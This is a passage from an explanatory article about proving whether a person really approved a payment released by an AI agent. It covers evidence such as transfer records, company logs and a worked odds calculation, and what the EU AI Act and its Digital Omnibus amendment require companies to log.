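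The last row may matter most. If a thief did sign for Chen, it was probably someone with inside knowledge, and tracing the money may identify them. In the 4Finance case, the money went to the borrower's own account and then to her son's, which did not help her case. In the Easybank case, the fraudsters had opened an account in their victim's name and sent the money straight from it to one of their own accounts.

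Chen directly controls very little on this list. The Swedish court asked the holder for evidence because the holder knows what happened to the code. That reasoning applies to the passcode but not to the registry, the app or the agent's log, which belong to the company or its suppliers. If the company expects Chen to show that a theft is plausible, it should have to hand over those records, and a court could reasonably hold it against the company if they had disappeared.

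A single good piece of evidence can change the picture. In the earlier invented example, the odds that a disputed signature was genuine were 5 to 2. Suppose investigators find something ten times as common among theft victims as among people who falsely deny signing:

$$\frac{5}{2} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The probability that the signature is genuine falls from 71% to 20%. Evidence ten times as common among approvers who falsely deny signing as among those who deny it truthfully would instead raise the probability from 71% to 96%. Much of this evidence is soon lost because cameras overwrite their footage and networks delete old records, so the company should ask everyone who holds it, on the evening of 9 June, to preserve it.

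### What the EU AI Act requires companies to record

The EU AI Act doesn't generally require companies to keep such evidence of a human approval. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require anyone to sign anything with their own key.

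The EU AI Act explicitly requires logs to record human verification for only one group of high-risk systems, those used for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The log must identify the people who verified a match. At least two competent people must also confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive the two-person check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. A phone that checks whether its user is Chen falls outside this group because it only confirms a claimed identity.

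These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The list covers systems that assess a private person's creditworthiness, but not an agent that releases a company's supplier payments. Even after December 2027, Chen's company would therefore have to keep its approval records because of its contracts, its auditors or financial regulation, rather than because of the Act. It would have to decide for itself how much evidence about the approver to store.
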